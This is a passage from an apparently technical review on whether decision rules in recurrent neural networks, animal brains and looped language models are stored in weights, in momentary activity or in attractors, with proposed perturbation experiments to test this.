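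Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the recurrent weights by a constant, either throughout the trial or only during the delay. The networks could still perform the task after small changes, and performance was more robust when the change was limited to the delay. A change that ends with the delay can affect the choice only through the network's state at the end of the delay, so the network must tolerate some error in that state. But this change is also shorter and doesn't affect evidence accumulation, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the network stores the rule.

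A more informative experiment would swap activity between the two contexts at the end of the delay, but only along the direction that separates the contexts. Swapping the whole state would necessarily swap the rules, because nothing else differs. The partial swap would test whether activity along that direction is enough to set the rule. If the network kept its original rule, the rule would have to depend on other activity as well.

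The fixed points in this study do not show whether the decision policy is a stable structure or a momentary state. The researchers searched for them while the evidence input was on, and kept one stable point for each of eight stimulus conditions in each context. The eight points for a context lay along a line, which the researchers call a line attractor. But each point belongs to a different input, like the points in the grid described earlier, so together they are not a line attractor in the sense used here. The networks kept some memory of the accumulated evidence after the stimulus ended. Searching for fixed points during the delay would help show whether each rule has an attractor of its own.

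### Policies acquired in activity

In meta-reinforcement learning, a network whose weights have been fixed after training has to work out what to do from rewards, rather than from a cue that tells it which trained rule to apply. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on many two-armed bandit problems, in which it repeatedly chooses left or right and each option gives a reward with an unknown probability. The network's inputs include its previous choice and the reward that followed. After training, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the network on new problems.

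The network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for such problems. It took longer when the reward probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 than when they were 0.25 and 0.75. Networks trained on problems where the two probabilities always added up to 1 found the better option faster, because each reward gave information about both options. In another simulation, the network adjusted its choices faster when payoffs were volatile than when they were stable. Its learning rate in these tests was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to update its weights during training.

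Two copies of this network with the same weights can respond differently to the same input, one choosing left and the other right, if they have each made many choices on different problems. The preference resembles a policy because it lasts across choices and determines them. But it exists only in the network's activity, so resetting the state erases it, while the procedure for acquiring a preference is in the weights and survives the reset. Over a whole problem, the preference is evidence accumulated from rewards instead of moving dots, but it serves as the decision rule for any single choice.

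*A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (Vedovati, Monosov and colleagues, 2026) divides these roles between two networks. The fast network must remember a location on a circle and then reach to the target that matches it under one of four rules. The slow network, which represents non-neuronal brain cells called astrocytes, selects a rule for each trial. It receives only its last selection and whether a reward followed. The correct rule changes without warning after 3 to 25 trials, and selecting it does not always bring a reward.

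The slow network's selection multiplies the fast network's connections. So when the rule changes, the slow network's state and the fast network's effective weights change, but the trained weights of the whole system stay the same. Vedovati and colleagues therefore describe their trained models as having a fixed policy that responds to its inputs.

In the example analysed, continued reward keeps the slow state circling within a region that corresponds to the current rule. A missing reward removes this cycle and creates another in the region of a different rule. The state moves towards the new cycle over several trials, and the selection changes when the state crosses the boundary. In networks trained with less reliable rewards, the state moved more slowly, so these networks took more unrewarded trials to switch. The networks are therefore accumulating evidence about the rule itself, over trials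 instead of milliseconds.

Some evidence suggests that brains also learn on two time scales. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* reports that mice improved their trial-by-trial learning over many sessions of a task with changing reward probabilities. It also reports that the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe, mediates this improvement.

### Changes of engagement

An animal's choices can also change when the experimenter has changed neither the task nor the cue. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, analysed 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right. They modelled the probability of a rightward choice as

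1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where x contains the contrast of the pattern, with a sign for its side, along with the previous choice and the previous side. The weights w and the bias b depend on a hidden state, which can change from one trial to the next. In this model, "state" means a mode of behaviour rather than a vector of activations.

A model with three hidden states fitted the choices well. The stimulus had a large weight in the engaged state and a small weight in the other two, in which the mouse was biased to the left or the right. One example mouse was correct on 90% of trials when engaged and on 60% and 58% in the biased states. The median expected stay was 24 trials in the engaged state and 13 and 12 in the biased ones, and 83% of sessions included at least one switch. For every mouse, the three-state model predicted choices better than one in which the weights drifted gradually,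 although models with four or five states did slightly better still.

A push along the line attractor would not produce this pattern. The table gives the probability of a rightward choice for made-up values of the stimulus weight w and bias b. A strong stimulus is coded as −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

| | Strong stimulus on the left | Strong stimulus on the right |
|---|---|---|
| w = 5, b = 0 | 1% | 99% |
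| w = 5, b = 1.5 | 3% | over 99% |
| w = 1, b = 1.5 | 62% | 92% |

With a high stimulus weight, a moderate bias mainly affects difficult trials. Frequent errors on easy trials require a low stimulus weight or a very large bias. The biased mice had a low stimulus weight as well as a bias, so the evidence had less influence on their choices.

A network that gives evidence less weight may still be following the same rule. Suppose motion evidence has a lasting effect of 2 and colour evidence has none. If disengagement reduces the effect of motion to 1 and leaves colour at 0, the network follows the same rule less reliably, provided its internal noise has not also fallen. If the effect of colour rises to 1 as well, the rule has changed. The mouse task had only one kind of sensory evidence, so it can't be used to make this comparison. The rats in *Diurnal rhythms of choice* seem closer to following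 the same rule less reliably, because their hidden states differed mainly in the weight of the stimulus. In Ashwood and colleagues' mice, the previous choice and reward also mattered more in the biased states, which is harder to explain as a weaker version of the same rule.

The switches may depend on recent events. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* analysed data from 123 mice and found that a model performed better when past choices, stimuli and rewards could influence the switches. This suggests that activity or chemical signals carry information from trial to trial, much as in the network that infers its rule from rewards.

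Orlandi, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed context-dependent choice information in mouse posterior cortex*, compared cortical activity during high and low attention, which they inferred from changes in pupil size. Seven mice chose between two striped patterns while the researchers imaged ten areas at the back of the cortex. The choice axes in the two attention states had a correlation of 0.72. With high attention, activity for left and right choices was further apart on easy trials than on difficult ones. With low attention, this difference was not significant, though that alone does not show that it was smaller.

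Another test used 50-unit networks trained to reproduce the animals' choices, with attention as an extra input. Higher attention made choices depend more steeply on the evidence, while the choice axis stayed nearly the same. The networks also gave sensible responses at attention levels between the two used in training. Attention therefore acted more like a gradual adjustment to one decision rule than a switch between rules.

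But the stable choice axis does not show that the rule stayed the same, because the line of fixed points in Mante and colleagues' network keeps nearly the same direction even when the cue changes the rule completely. The selection vectors and effective inputs are more informative, but Orlandi and colleagues did not calculate them. Applying pulses of relevant and irrelevant evidence at each attention level would show whether attention changes only the size of the pulses' lasting effects or also the ratio between them.

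Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, inactivated parts of the cortex in 54 mice performing an evidence-accumulation task. Inactivation tended to increase side bias when the mice were engaged and to reduce it when they were already biased. If inactivation only added a fixed push, its effect would not depend on strategy in this way. Different dynamics could explain the result, but a simpler possibility is that almost any disturbance could make an unbiased animal more biased and a strongly biased one less so. Measuring how inactivation changes the weight mice give the evidence, as well as their bias, would help separate these explanations.

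### Role and time scale

A policy and the evidence on a trial differ in kind because they have different roles. In the linear example, changing the policy changes the multipliers on the evidence, while changing the state adds to the total. A rule kept across a delay and a running total are distinct even when the same activity holds both for the same length of time. The separation is less clear in a nonlinear network, where the total can alter the weight of later evidence, as it does at a choice point.

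Whether something counts as lasting structure or passing activity depends on the time scale. A rule signal with a time constant of 10 s barely fades during a 750 ms stimulus, so an analyst can treat it as constant for that trial. Over a session of several minutes, the same signal is a changing state, and during training even the weights change.

The analyst therefore has to decide how long a trial is before asking where the policy is. In the bandit problems, a preference for the left option is a policy if a trial is one choice, but accumulated evidence if a trial is a whole problem. A decision policy can also be part of the momentary state, as it must be when the cue is brief, so a rule found in activity can still be a policy.

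### Stable behaviour without an attractor

One objection to looking for policies in attractors is that networks without fixed-point memory can follow a policy just as consistently. One such network has eight units in a row. At each step, every unit passes its value to the next one, the first unit takes in the new evidence, and the readout sums all eight values. After the eight samples in the report's first example, the readout is +2.4, their exact sum. The network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same samples.

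Like the chain of neuron groups described earlier, this network has no slow mode, because all its discrete eigenvalues are 0. An analyst who looked for one would wrongly conclude that the network remembers nothing. The eigenvalues don't fully describe this network, because its matrix lacks a full set of eigenvectors. The network does remember the samples, but only briefly. One step after the last sample, the first sample drops out and the sum falls to +1.9, and after eight steps no samples remain.

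The objection is correct. The oscillating solutions to the context task support it, as do the sequential activity during the delay in Zhang and colleagues' study and the cycles in Vedovati and colleagues' slow network. "Stable" has two meanings here, and neither implies the other. A policy is stable if the network applies the same rule from trial to trial. Fixed weights, the same cue and a reset of the state are enough for that. A fixed point is stable if nearby states return to it.

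If an attractor holds the rule, the network should return to applying it as before after a small push on the activity that carries it. The network should also keep the rule when the delay is much longer than in training. The row of eight units does not keep its evidence over such a delay. A network that holds the rule in a cycle can do both, so doing so is evidence of an attractor but not specifically of a fixed point.

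### What the tests need in other systems

These tests require a system that applies the same update map repeatedly, a state that the experimenter can set and reset, and inputs that let the rule and the evidence vary separately. An ordinary transformer, the usual architecture for language models, does not meet the first requirement because its layers have different weights. The next layer may change a state that the previous layer left unchanged.

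Looped, or recurrent-depth, language models have a repeated map because they pass their activity through the same block of layers many times. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and Arroyo (2026) found that in many of the models they studied, each layer in the block converges to its own fixed point, so the activity repeats the same cycle on each pass. Not every looped model behaves this way. In *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), the Huginn model shrank small perturbations, but the other four configurations tested did not. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) comes closest to the push test, since it calculates Jacobians at the states a model visits, perturbs those states and follows the difference over later passes. But *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines a fixed point for a particular input text, and *Stabilizing Recurrent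 Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats reaching such a point as the end of the reasoning about that text. These fixed points therefore resemble the outcome of a trial more than a policy. To look for a policy, an experimenter could change only the instruction in a text, transfer part of the resulting activity into a run with the original instruction, and test which instruction the model follows on new material.
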